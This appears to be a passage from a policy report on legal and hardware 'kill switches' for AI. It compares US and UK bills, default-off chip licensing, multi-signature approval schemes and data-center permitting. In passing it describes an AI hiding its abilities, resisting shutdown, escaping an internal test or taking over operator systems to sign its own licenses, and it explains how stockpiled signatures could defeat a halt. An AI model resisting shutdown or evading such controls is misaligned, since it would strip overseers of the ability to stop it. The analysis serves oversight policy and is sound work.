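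He also expects companies to do only what the government requires instead of competing on safety. That could happen, because the draft would require companies to have certain abilities, but the shutdown standards it tells DHS to publish would be voluntary. A company could technically comply with a procedure it had barely practiced. Requiring regular drills, as the British proposal does, would make that harder.

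He also objects that American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, so the bill could put American ones at a disadvantage. The duty to keep a shutdown capability seems unlikely by itself to do much harm to a company earning at least $500 million from a model, especially as OpenAI already has a procedure for pausing its agents. A badly judged shutdown order could do far more harm, because customers might move to a service that the US government can't interrupt.

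Reason also reports a broader criticism, that the bill may be a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, though the draft's July 13 date counts against this. The article's comparison with a 2010 proposal is a more serious problem for Lieu. That proposal would have given the federal government an "internet kill switch" for severe emergencies, and its backers gave up partly because people feared for free speech and for the security of a network with a single point of control. Thierer has similar First Amendment concerns about AI. The power in Lieu's bill is narrower, since it reaches one company's system at a time, but many people now get information through those systems.

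### Britain's last-resort powers

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a power to shut down data centers, as an amendment to a bill that updates the country's rules for protecting important computer networks. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would let the government make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system there, in an "AI security or operational emergency".

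The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe all of the following:

1. Something has compromised the security or operation of an important network or information system.
2. An AI system that a data center uses or deploys has caused the compromise or contributed to it.
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe large-scale harm to human life.

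An AI system could meet the test whether it acted by itself or on a criminal's instructions, so the test is broader than Lieu's loss-of-control scenario, which requires the system to pursue a goal nobody intended. It's narrower in other respects, because a system that hid its abilities or resisted shutdown wouldn't meet the test unless it had also helped to compromise a network.

The regulations would have to require operators of data centers that train or run AI to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, give the Secretary of State a secure way to reach them, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, operators would also have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent a repeat before the site could resume.

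Much of this makes it more likely that a stop order will arrive and that staff will know how to carry it out. A drill can reveal a broken phone line, or a backup generator that keeps a hall running after someone cuts the main supply, but it can't do much about an operator who doesn't want to comply. To deal with such operators, NC12 would make ignoring the regulations a crime and would allow the government to close premises or turn off systems itself, while the American bill relies on fines and lawsuits.

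Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have to report the reasons to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. An operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel or change the government's requirements and order compensation. But NC12 expressly attaches this right only to the enforcement powers, such as closing premises, so an operator who obeyed the original shutdown order at once might have to rely on the ordinary law for challenging ministers' decisions.

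The clause would also require guidance for planning and licensing authorities on how to use their existing powers to help. A planning authority might, for example, ask whether a proposed site had the necessary shutdown equipment. That would connect the switch to construction, but it wouldn't make AI risk a ground for granting or refusing approval to build.

Sobel worked on the amendment with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules. Eleven other MPs supported it, including Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members. Sobel, quoted in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, argues that coordinated cyberattacks or a superintelligent AI outside human control could do enormous damage and that Britain isn't prepared. The government hadn't endorsed the proposal when Computer Weekly reported on it in *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

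Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, said on X that the power would help if the government believed somebody was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. The wording of NC12 doesn't support this. A system counts as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in Britain, or the providers of essential services, can use it. A secret model still in training wouldn't meet that condition, and the power also requires a compromised network. ControlAI also overstates the clause by calling it a legal definition of superintelligence. The word appears only in a list of subjects for the government's six-monthly reports on possible emergencies.

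### The version in the House of Lords

The House of Commons hadn't considered NC12 by June 3, 2026. By August the bill was in the House of Lords, where Lord Clement-Jones proposed a revised version of the clause. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which goes up to August 14, includes it among the amendments to be scrutinized in committee before any vote by the full House.

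His version partly covers unreleased models, because the emergency could come from any AI system "operating from data centres", whether or not the public can use it. An agent that escaped from an internal test could therefore meet that part of the definition. The Hugging Face breach probably still wouldn't meet the full definition, because nothing reported about it suggests a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life.

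The Lords version places duties on AI providers, meaning anyone who deploys AI systems on a substantial scale, as well as on data center operators. This could help when the provider and operator are different companies, because the government could order the provider to stop one model without shutting down everyone else's equipment in the building. The duties might also apply to a company that serves British users from computers abroad, though British officials couldn't physically switch those computers off themselves.

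NC12 creates a crime without stating the punishment. Lord Clement-Jones's version sets a maximum of two years in prison, or six months if a lower court hears the case. The new paragraph on punishment changed the numbering, so the provisions on written notice and the High Court now refer to the wrong paragraphs. Parliament could easily correct this, but until it did, an operator's route to the court would be unclear.

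Both versions are stop orders that become default-off after a shutdown. A data center that has never received an order can run indefinitely without anyone's permission. Once the government has shut it down, it stays off until it completes the required steps and someone approves its restart. Neither version specifies who would decide or sets a deadline for the decision. After the restart, the data center could again run indefinitely. To keep the rule default-off after a restart, the regulations would need to set an expiry date for the permission to resume.

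### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI below that level. They announced the bill on September 3, 2026, and unveiled it on September 23.

The ban's scope depends on how superintelligence is defined. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes the later bill as covering a system that exceeds human performance across most tasks. An AI that only matched human abilities would be illegal under the earlier wording but not necessarily under the later one. Both versions also ban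 any system capable of planning the disempowerment of humanity.

The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Companies building advanced AI would then need a federal charter, as well as the department's approval to release an advanced model. They would also have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities. The bill would separately ban what Casar calls "AI building AI", in which AI systems develop their own successors.

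This pause is default-off by law, because it would never end if the department never opened. A president who opposed the department could delay it by not nominating anyone to run it, but that would prolong the pause, so developers would have a strong interest in getting the department staffed. Under a stop order, by contrast, delay benefits the developer.

The pause differs from the renewable permission in a licensed chip because it would end once the department issued its rules and wouldn't return by itself. A company could lose its charter for breaking the law, but the sponsors' summary contains no requirement for periodic renewal.

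The pause also has no switch, so a company could physically continue training on its existing accelerators. The sponsors rely on punishment to prevent this. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could have to surrender their technology to the government for destruction, and could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced, permanent dissolution. These penalties should deter large public companies, whose executives have a lot to lose, but would work less well against people who expected to avoid detection or were outside the United States.

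Casar has said that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", so companies could presumably keep serving existing models during the pause. The data centers would stay open, and their accelerators could also train new models, so regulators would have to find out what the accelerators were being used for. The rule would also need a clear limit on how much training is allowed, and the summary doesn't include one.

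Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill, saying in a statement that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't gamble on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). A pause would give safety research more time, but other countries might use that time to catch up. To address this, Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence projects abroad, though the pause at home wouldn't depend on those efforts succeeding.

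### What happens if the authority does nothing?

That question separates the proposals more reliably than their names do.

| Proposal | What it could stop | If the authority does nothing | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI systems that companies offer to others | They keep running | Stop order |
| NC12 and the Lords version, before a shutdown | Data centers and AI systems | They keep running | Stop order |
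| NC12 and the Lords version, after a shutdown | The site or system that the government shut down | It stays off | Default-off by law until restart |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, during the pause | Development of the most advanced AI | It stays illegal | Default-off by law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, after the pause | Release of advanced models | New models stay unreleased, but approved ones keep running | Approval before release |
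| Petrie's licensed chip, for comparison | Any chip with the security blocks | It stops when its license runs out | Default-off by hardware |

Legislators have practical reasons to prefer stop orders to default-off systems. Companies could obey a stop order with the hardware they already own, and it wouldn't burden their customers until someone issued it. If a default-off system shut down by accident, customers would blame the legislators who had voted for it.

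The equipment and drills in NC12 would also work for a default-off rule that required operators to shut down when their approval to run lapsed. Such a rule would need no new chips.

### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

The elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January 2027. Lau and colleagues put the majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their choice of candidate.

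Lieu gained influence on November 18, when House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. Moran, his Republican cosponsor, will help lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members from both parties and plans to advise Congress when AI systems malfunction. Lieu wants the House to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends on January 3. Otherwise he will have to introduce it again, and could then rewrite the exemption for tests.

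It may also have to compete with the FRONTIER Act, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. That bill would require independent audits of AI companies and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk, according to Scripps News. Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. They disagree partly over state laws. The original version would have blocked states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers, while Trahan's revision would let states keep stricter rules. Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, so he and Trahan might be able to combine their bills.

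The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act will be harder to pass than the Kill Switch Act because it's much more restrictive and its sponsors come from the progressive wing of the Democratic Party. News reports in September called it unlikely to pass, partly because Republicans controlled Congress. That will soon change, but even if every Democrat in the new Senate supported the bill, it would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require there.

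Any of these bills would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. He has resisted calls for more government oversight of AI, and in June he chose a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government before release. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need the votes of at least 11 Republican senators and, unless they win some of the undecided House seats, 31 Republican representatives.

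## Who would hold the approval to run?

The AI Kill Switch Act and the British amendment NC12 would let a senior member of the government decide when to stop an AI system. Someone else could hold the approval to run, and the choice of holder would matter more, because the holder could stop data centers by not signing. The candidates are the company that operates the data center, the chip maker, a minister or security department, an independent regulator, a court, several bodies signing jointly, and an international authority.

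In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. The designers of a default-off system also have to decide what happens when whoever has the power to approve running doesn't respond.

### The politics of doing nothing

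An official who wants to issue a stop order needs evidence and legal grounds, and will take the blame if the order turns out to be a mistake. The safe choice for the official is to wait, and the data center keeps running in the meantime.

Under default-off, the data center stops unless the official keeps signing. A politician who wants a halt can get one by delaying a signature, without having to win an argument for it. A vacant post or a lapse in the department's funding could also stop the chips, even if nobody wanted a halt. If a license needs a particular person's signature to be valid, that person has a veto over all the computing the license covers.

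There would also be pressure in the other direction, because every customer who depends on the chips would want the renewals to continue. An authority that has to sign millions of licenses a day would almost certainly automate the work, and a computer would then renew every license until a person told it to stop. Officials would again have to order a stop, which means someone would have to notice the danger, act and justify the decision. The chips would still stop if an owner blocked messages or a cable broke, but not if the officials failed to pay attention. For the chips to stop when officials do nothing, the signing computer's own permission would have to expire, perhaps weekly, unless a named person renewed it.

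The export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 involved both kinds of politics. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and that the company withdrew both models within hours. The department most likely used an "is informed" letter, which can impose an export-license requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed US approval before foreign nationals could use the models. The department had to act to take the models away, but after that it could keep foreign users out by doing nothing.

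### Comparing the candidates

Nobody has ever held this kind of approval, so the ratings below are judgments. The speeds cover only the time it would take to decide to refuse approval, not the time it would take to stop the chips.

| Key holder | Speed | Expertise | Resistance to pressure | Accountability | If it falls silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Minutes | Knows its own models best | Weak, since stopping costs it money | To its owners and customers | Its own site stops |
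| Chip maker | Hours | Strong on chips, weaker on models | Weak against big customers and its home government | Mainly to shareholders | Every chip it licenses stops |
| Minister or security department | Hours | Depends on its agencies | Weak against political pressure | To voters and the legislature | Every covered chip stops |
| Independent regulator | Days | Strong if it can hire specialists | Moderate, with fixed terms and a secure budget | Indirect, through legislation and courts | Every covered chip stops |
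| Court | Days to months | Depends on expert witnesses | Strong | Written reasons and appeals | Every covered chip stops |
| Several bodies jointly | Depends on how many must refuse | Can combine different kinds | Depends on how many must sign | Easy for each to blame the others | Depends on how many must sign |
| International authority | Slow, unless members delegate | Can recruit worldwide | Depends on its most powerful members | To governments, with no voters of its own | Chips in many countries stop |

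Most plans let **the operator** act first. In November 2026, experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel also wants developers of large systems to show that they can shut those systems down.

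An operator that signs its own licenses is only promising to stop itself. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, says the government first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw in Fable 5 or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic says a tester had found a narrow way around the model's safeguards, which exposed only minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. The company may have been right, but it was judging its own product, with a lot of revenue at stake. Self-signed licenses would still protect against theft, because stolen chips would stop working. They would do little against an AI agent that had taken over the operator's computers, because the agent might be able to sign the licenses itself.

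**The chip maker** already signs the firmware that its chips accept, so it could probably start sooner than anyone else. But it would have to refuse its own customers, and it has no special knowledge of what their models can do. The Commerce Department, which has used "is informed" letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, might also claim a similar power over licenses for chips already sold. That would give the U.S. government partial control of the company's key.

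US military policy is another obstacle. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a presidential memorandum from June 2026, NSPM-11, which requires US security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. A chip maker with the only key could disable such a system by not answering requests for approval, so the military would need an exemption or its own key.

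**A minister or security department** can decide quickly, as the Commerce Department did, and voters can eventually remove the people responsible. But being so close to politics also makes this holder the most likely to use the key against a company it dislikes, a risk discussed later in this section.

**An independent regulator** would gain experience with each renewal, and fixed terms for its leaders could protect them from being dismissed over one unpopular refusal. It would still rely on the few outside specialists who can test the models. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so they can keep working with them. Newsom's panel suggested that the state license auditors and consider assigning their work, instead of letting companies hire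 them. That would help with pressure from industry, but a legislature could still threaten the regulator's budget.

**A court** is the most independent of the domestic candidates. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to shut down a dangerous system in the United States today is through the courts, because neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power fast enough. However, a court would be a poor choice for routine renewals. The key holder has to watch many sites continuously, which doesn't suit judges, who decide disputes brought to them. A backlog of cases would also delay renewals and stop the chips.

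The most workable domestic arrangement would probably divide these jobs. A regulator could handle ordinary renewals, a minister could issue a stop order when a decision is needed within days, and a court could hear complaints about both. This avoids giving one body every power, but all the data centers could still shut down if the regulator failed to renew their approvals.

### How many signatures should a license need?

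Requiring several signatures can reduce that risk or make it much worse. If a license needs k signatures out of n, any k holders can keep the chips running. Stopping the chips takes n − k + 1 holders who withhold their signatures, leaving only k − 1 to sign. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so any rule that makes it harder for a few holders to stop the chips makes it easier for a few to keep them running.

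The table assumes that the holders must renew every license each week, that each holder is unavailable in 1% of weeks, and that the absences are independent.

| Signatures needed | Holders who can keep the chips running | Holders who can stop everything | Chance of at least one missed renewal in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 41% |
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.005% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.5% |
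| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 79% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 93% |

With three holders who must all sign, the chance that everyone is available in a given week is 0.99³, or about 97%. The chance of 52 such weeks in a row is about 21%, so the chance of at least one missed renewal in a year is about 79%. If two signatures are enough, a renewal is missed only when at least two holders are unavailable. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03% in a given week and 1.5% over a year.

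A longer validity period would make unintended shutdowns less likely in the unanimous system. Suppose each license lasted two weeks and the holders still renewed it every week. The chips would then stop only after two missed weeks in a row. The yearly risk would fall from 79% to about 4%, but a deliberate refusal would take one to two weeks to stop the chips. The 4% is optimistic because it assumes that missing one week doesn't make missing the next more likely. A holder who misses one week because of a coup or a dispute over who may sign will probably miss the next one too.

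Deliberate refusals aren't random either, since two allied governments in a group of three could agree to refuse together. Under a two-of-three rule, they could also renew approval over the third holder's objection. The formula counts holders, so it overstates how widely power is spread if some holders take instructions from others.

Giving several officials separate powers to shut down a system also gives each of them an effective veto, even if the system is on by default. If Congress passed Lieu's bill and California adopted the panel's recommendation, either Homeland Security or a state official could shut down some of the same systems.

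TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* warns that a shutdown power in too few hands becomes a political or commercial weapon, while one in too many hands is useless when it matters most. The second warning applies to a stop order that several people must approve, but not to a license that several people must renew. If renewal must be unanimous, each additional signer makes an unwanted halt more likely.

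### Buterin's weekly signatures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the best-known proposal for joint signing in *d/acc*, a January 2025 blog post that favors developing defensive technologies faster than dangerous ones. He wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by roughly 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people more time to prepare for powerful AI.

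Windows Central reports that every piece of industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip and would keep running only if it received three signatures each week from major international bodies, one of which would have to be non-military. The signatures would be "device-independent", so the same three would work on every machine.

Under Buterin's rule, the signers could therefore unlock all industrial AI hardware or none of it, whereas Petrie's licenses would let an authority renew some chips' licenses and refuse others. A government among the signers couldn't shut down a rival's data centers while keeping its own running, make an exception for its army, or reward friendly companies with renewals. It would lose the use of its own AI hardware whenever it refused, which should discourage it from refusing as a bargaining tactic.

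Signers wouldn't all be equally discouraged, though. Most AI computing power is in the United States, so a signer from a country with few data centers could threaten a worldwide halt with little harm to itself.

Signing would be easy. Petrie's blocks could need millions of signatures a second across the world's chips, but Buterin's system needs only one set of three a week, and the holders could keep their keys offline between uses. In exchange, the chips would need a reliable way to tell the date. If a chip accepted any set of signatures newer than the last one it had used, its owner could store it for a year, save the 52 sets issued in that time, and use them one by one to run the chip for another year after a halt began. A tamper-resistant clock would prevent this, if the owner couldn't interfere with it.

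The all-or-nothing rule also makes the system useless for smaller emergencies. If one company's agent were breaking into hospitals, the signers could stop it only by stopping every other company too. Buterin's switch could supplement chip-specific licenses or stop orders, but it couldn't replace them. If all three signatures were necessary and each set lasted only a week, the 79% figure from the table would apply, and each missed renewal would shut down industrial AI hardware worldwide.

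Coinlive reports that one critic called the plan naive without military enforcement, which the critic thought would never happen. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but said almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult in some way. His reply is a reasonable defense of working on a hard idea, but it doesn't explain what would stop a country from making AI hardware without the trusted chip.

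NSPM-11 is a more immediate obstacle for the United States. The memorandum directs agencies to prevent foreign adversaries from helping to disable computers that the US military relies on, and an adversary with any control over one of the three signatures could do that. Exempting military hardware would solve this problem, but it would also give up the equal treatment that makes Buterin's proposal attractive.

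### A council of two governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) covers in more detail who would make the decisions. It includes a draft treaty that would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using existing models. A site with 100,000 Nvidia H100s working at full speed would reach the 10²⁴ limit in less than three hours.

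Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access while the members developed tamper-resistant checks to put on the chips.

Two bodies would run the agreement:

- The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. It would set overall policy, control the budget and approve inspections of suspicious sites. Any positive decision would need both members to agree.
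- The Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check what they were doing, and propose changes to the limits. The council would appoint its Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall that person early. Either council member could veto the body's decisions.

Consensus is slow, so the Director-General could change the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is a sensible check on an overconfident official, but it also lets either government end an emergency restriction by withholding approval.

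The treaty's ban on the largest training runs is permanent unless the United States and China both agree to change it, so neither could lawfully restart frontier training by refusing to negotiate. Deadlock could still weaken enforcement, because the article on the council appears to let either country block an inspection of one of its own sites. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having each country's intelligence agencies keep checking on the other country.

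Under the draft treaty, a developer would need approval to start a medium-sized run lawfully, and the treaty would presume that unauthorized development beyond its limits was aimed at superintelligence. The members would respond to violations with diplomacy, sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures to disrupt the project. But the chips would keep working if the council said nothing, so the draft isn't a kill switch. If the council also had to renew a license for every chip, its consensus rule would amount to requiring two of two signatures, and China and the United States could each stop the other's data centers. NSPM-11 again rules this out for systems that the US military depends on, unless a president changes the policy.

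Other countries wouldn't have a vote unless the council admitted them as members, though it could invite some of them to join its discussions. Scher and colleagues defend the small council on the grounds that the agreement is easier to change when fewer parties have to agree. A small council would also be less likely to miss a renewal. With the same 1% chance of absence for each member, a council of two that renewed licenses weekly would have a 65% chance of missing at least one renewal in a year, compared with 93% for a council of five. A government without a seat might still refuse to let the United States and China decide whether its hospitals can use AI.

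Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't policymakers or experts in international law, and that there wasn't enough political will for such an agreement in 2025. Their draft is most useful as an example of what an international key holder would need besides the key, including staff, inspectors, a budget and a way to break a deadlock.

### When the rightful holder abuses the key

Splitting a key protects against thieves but not against abuse by people entitled to use it. The newsletter Nonzero points out that in June 2026 the Trump administration had access to Mythos, the more powerful of the two Anthropic models, when the public couldn't use either. It warns that a president with that kind of authority could in theory use the strongest AI for repression while keeping it from rivals. Chip licenses would make this easier on a large scale, because whoever held the key could renew the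 licenses for the government's own chips and those of its allies and let everyone else's run out.

Critics saw signs of favoritism in the June order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, that the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and that the defense secretary publicly celebrated the order. In his view, the letter stated no standard and relied on disputed facts. Just Security argues that without a formal process, people will suspect officials of choosing winners for personal or political reasons.

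The order also hurt people it was supposed to protect. CEPA, a think tank that works on US-European relations, says cyber defenders, including some in allied countries, lost tools they had been using. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis disagrees that the order was a deliberate kill switch against Europe. He thinks it may have reflected a legitimate security concern, even if the response was misguided or excessive. His reading is plausible, since the order also kept American customers from using the models. But people outside the government had no published standard to check the decision against, so even an honest official would have had trouble proving good faith.

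The risk of abuse could grow as AI improves. The Institute for Law & AI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* starts from the hypothesis that, without preventive measures, advances in AI will strengthen the executive branch relative to Congress and the courts, partly because fast-moving events will lead to more use of emergency powers. An approval to run would add to the executive branch's power, because a president wouldn't need to declare an emergency to stop a critic's data center if a subordinate could leave its renewal unsigned.

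### How would an operator appeal against silence?

Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process before the government switches frontier models on and off. Two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly supported a government power to block dangerous models after a third party had assessed them, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". These safeguards usually mean written reasons, time limits, a right of appeal, and compensation for mistakes. All of them are harder to apply to a refusal to renew than to a stop order.

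A stop order is a document that the operator can read and a judge can compare with the law, but a license that never arrives comes with no explanation. The operator may not know whether the authority has refused to renew it or the authority's computer has failed. The law could treat any missed renewal as a refusal after a few hours and require the authority to explain it within a day. Some evidence would have to stay secret, such as a description of how to make a model attack a power grid, so the judges would need access to it and to experts who understood it.

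On appeal, a court can let a data center keep running by suspending a stop order. Suspending a refusal to issue a license doesn't let the chips run, because they still have no license, so the court has to order someone to sign one.

It would also have to act quickly. Under the timetable in Lieu's bill, a company that asked for a refusal to be reconsidered could wait up to seven days for an answer. With three-day licenses renewed daily, the chips would stop two to three days after the refusal, so a company that was wrongly refused could lose four or five days of computing.

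One remedy is to give the court its own key, which it could use only to issue short licenses while hearing the case. The chips could then keep running even if the authority ignored the judge. But someone could steal this key too, and a judge with little technical knowledge could use it to keep a dangerous system running.

A simpler remedy is to require the authority to issue a final license with every refusal, lasting long enough for an urgent hearing. A seven-day license would add about 8% to a 90-day training run, which is a tolerable risk in most disputes. When the risk is not tolerable, the authority could issue a separate stop order. It would then have to act and give reasons in the most urgent cases, where mistakes would also be most likely.

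Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal license for a continuing activity generally doesn't expire while an agency is considering a timely request to renew it. This rule protects businesses from slow officials, but it is the opposite of default-off. Unless Congress made an exception for AI licenses, the legal permission to run could continue after the chips had stopped.

An emergency order can have an end date, after which the equipment may run again, but a refusal keeps the chips off until someone signs an approval. If the law made licenses resume automatically after 30 days, the chips would no longer be off by default. The law could instead require a new decision with new reasons every 30 days, and let the operator go straight to court if the authority missed the deadline.

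Having to pay compensation for a wrongful shutdown would make the holder of the approval think harder before refusing it. At $2.50 an hour for each accelerator, a site with 100,000 of them loses about $6 million of computing a day, so four or five days of wrongful shutdown would cost $24 million to $30 million. A government could afford that, but if it had to pay for reasonable refusals as well as unlawful ones, it might renew a license it had good reason to withhold.

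None of these remedies works well when the key holders are in different countries. An American judge can order an American regulator to sign, but not a Chinese ministry or an international body. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the member states would commit to a process for settling disputes, so a company would presumably have to persuade its own government to take up its case. An operator would have even less to appeal under Buterin's system, because no one could license a single site without switching the whole world's industrial AI hardware back on.

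## What do building and environmental permits decide today?

A company needs many permits to build a data center in the United States. Officials decide them on grounds such as noise, water and air pollution, and nobody has to approve the computing that the data center will do.

The Lighthouse campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, is a good example because much of its paperwork is public. Vantage Data Centers is building it with Oracle and OpenAI for $15 billion, according to Urban Milwaukee. The first phase needs 1,300 MW, enough for roughly 870,000 accelerators at the same power per accelerator as xAI's Colossus cluster.

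### How Port Washington approved a campus

Zoning rules determine how owners may use their land. In early 2025, Port Washington's elected Common Council wrote rules for a new type of zoning district for data centers. The April edition of the City of Port Washington's *Proposed Data Center Project FAQs* (2025) lists the problems officials wanted to address: the view from public roads, noise, and lights that could spoil stargazing at a nearby state park. They proposed a noise limit of 70 decibels, about as loud as a dishwasher.

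On May 20 the council approved annexing and rezoning the land, before anyone had announced which company would build or operate the data center. Officials defend this in the June edition of the City of Port Washington's *Proposed Data Center Project FAQs* (2025), arguing that companies should know the rules before they commit to a site. The announcement about Vantage came on June 11, according to the City of Port Washington's *Fact sheet* (2025), which dates from October and doesn't mention OpenAI or Oracle.

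In August the council approved a development agreement with Vantage, and the city's Plan Commission approved a "building, site and operations plan". A version of the City of Port Washington's *Development Agreement* (2025) that leaves the project's total cost blank gives examples of what such plans contain, and these are things like parking, lighting and landscaping rather than computing.

The Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources (DNR) handled most of the environmental permits. Its *Port Washington Data Center Proposal* lists approvals for wetlands, stormwater and air pollution, as well as the city's plans to extend its water and sewer lines. The city expects the campus to use 22,000 gallons of water on a peak day, about as much as 65 homes. Ozaukee Press' *Commission expands Port data center work hours* gives that figure as a daily average, and reports that the city has agreed to supply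 up to 1.2 million gallons a day if needed, about 55 times as much.

The air permits cover 45 diesel backup generators with a combined output of 87 MW, about 7% of what the first phase needs. The generators therefore couldn't keep most of the accelerators running if the grid connection failed. An authority planning to stop a site by cutting its power could learn from the air permit how much backup it would also have to switch off.

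Clean Wisconsin (2026), an environmental group, objected to the draft air permits because of the pollution. The DNR received hundreds of comments and issued the permit on June 12, 2026, as Ziehm reports in *Lawsuit filed over data center pollution permit*. Crews were already working around the clock on weekdays by March, according to the City of Port Washington's *Fact sheet* (2026). Refusing the permit in June would have blocked the generators but not the rest of the campus.

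| Approval | Who decides | Main question | Time at Port Washington | Typical grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Common Council | Is a data center a suitable use of this land? | January to May 2025 | Conflict with the city's plans for the area |
| Site and building plans | Plan Commission | Does the layout follow the zoning rules? | Commission approved them on August 28, 2025 | Breaking those rules |
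| Stormwater | DNR | Will construction send dirty runoff into waterways? | August 22 to December 11, 2025 | Poor runoff controls |
| Water and sewer extensions | Regional and state agencies | Are the pipes adequate and is water quality safe? | Applications in September 2025 | Inadequate design or capacity |
| State environmental analysis | DNR | How will the project affect the environment and the community? | DNR published it on December 9, 2025, and closed the matter on December 11 | None by itself; it informs the other decisions |
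| Air permits | DNR | Will the generators stay within pollution limits? | August 29, 2025, to June 12, 2026 | Too much pollution |
| Building permit | City | Do the structure, wiring and fire protection meet the codes? | Vantage had until July 1, 2026, to get one and start building | Plans that don't meet the codes |
| Certificate of occupancy | City | Can people safely use the finished building as intended? | At the end of each phase | Work that doesn't meet the codes |

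None of these decisions depends on what the accelerators will compute, whose models they will run, or whether those models are safe. Some local rules do depend on what kind of company is applying. For example, an ordinance from Mercer County, Kentucky, would allow data centers in its technology zone only if the applicant is a "hyperscaler" (one of the largest cloud companies) or works directly with one.

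### Would a fuller environmental review ask about AI?

The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued the DNR for not requiring a full environmental impact statement. According to the lawsuit, a Vantage representative texted the mayor that such a study would "kill the project". The group complains that the shorter analysis ignored effects on recreation and the climate impact of the extra power plants, among other things. Ziehm's account of the lawsuit doesn't mention what OpenAI might train or run there, so even the project's opponents were not asking for a review of AI risk.

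The DNR's list of approvals doesn't include a federal environmental review. Federal law requires one only when a federal agency takes some action, such as granting a permit, money or the use of public land. A private company building on its own land may not need any of those.

A federal environmental review might not cover AI risk. In 1983, in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy*, the Supreme Court held that regulators didn't have to consider the psychological harm that restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island might cause people who feared another accident. The Court required a close connection between a project's physical effects on the environment and the harm. Noise from a data center's cooling fans easily meets that test, but a cyberattack by a model trained there two years later probably doesn't.

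### Which approvals can run out?

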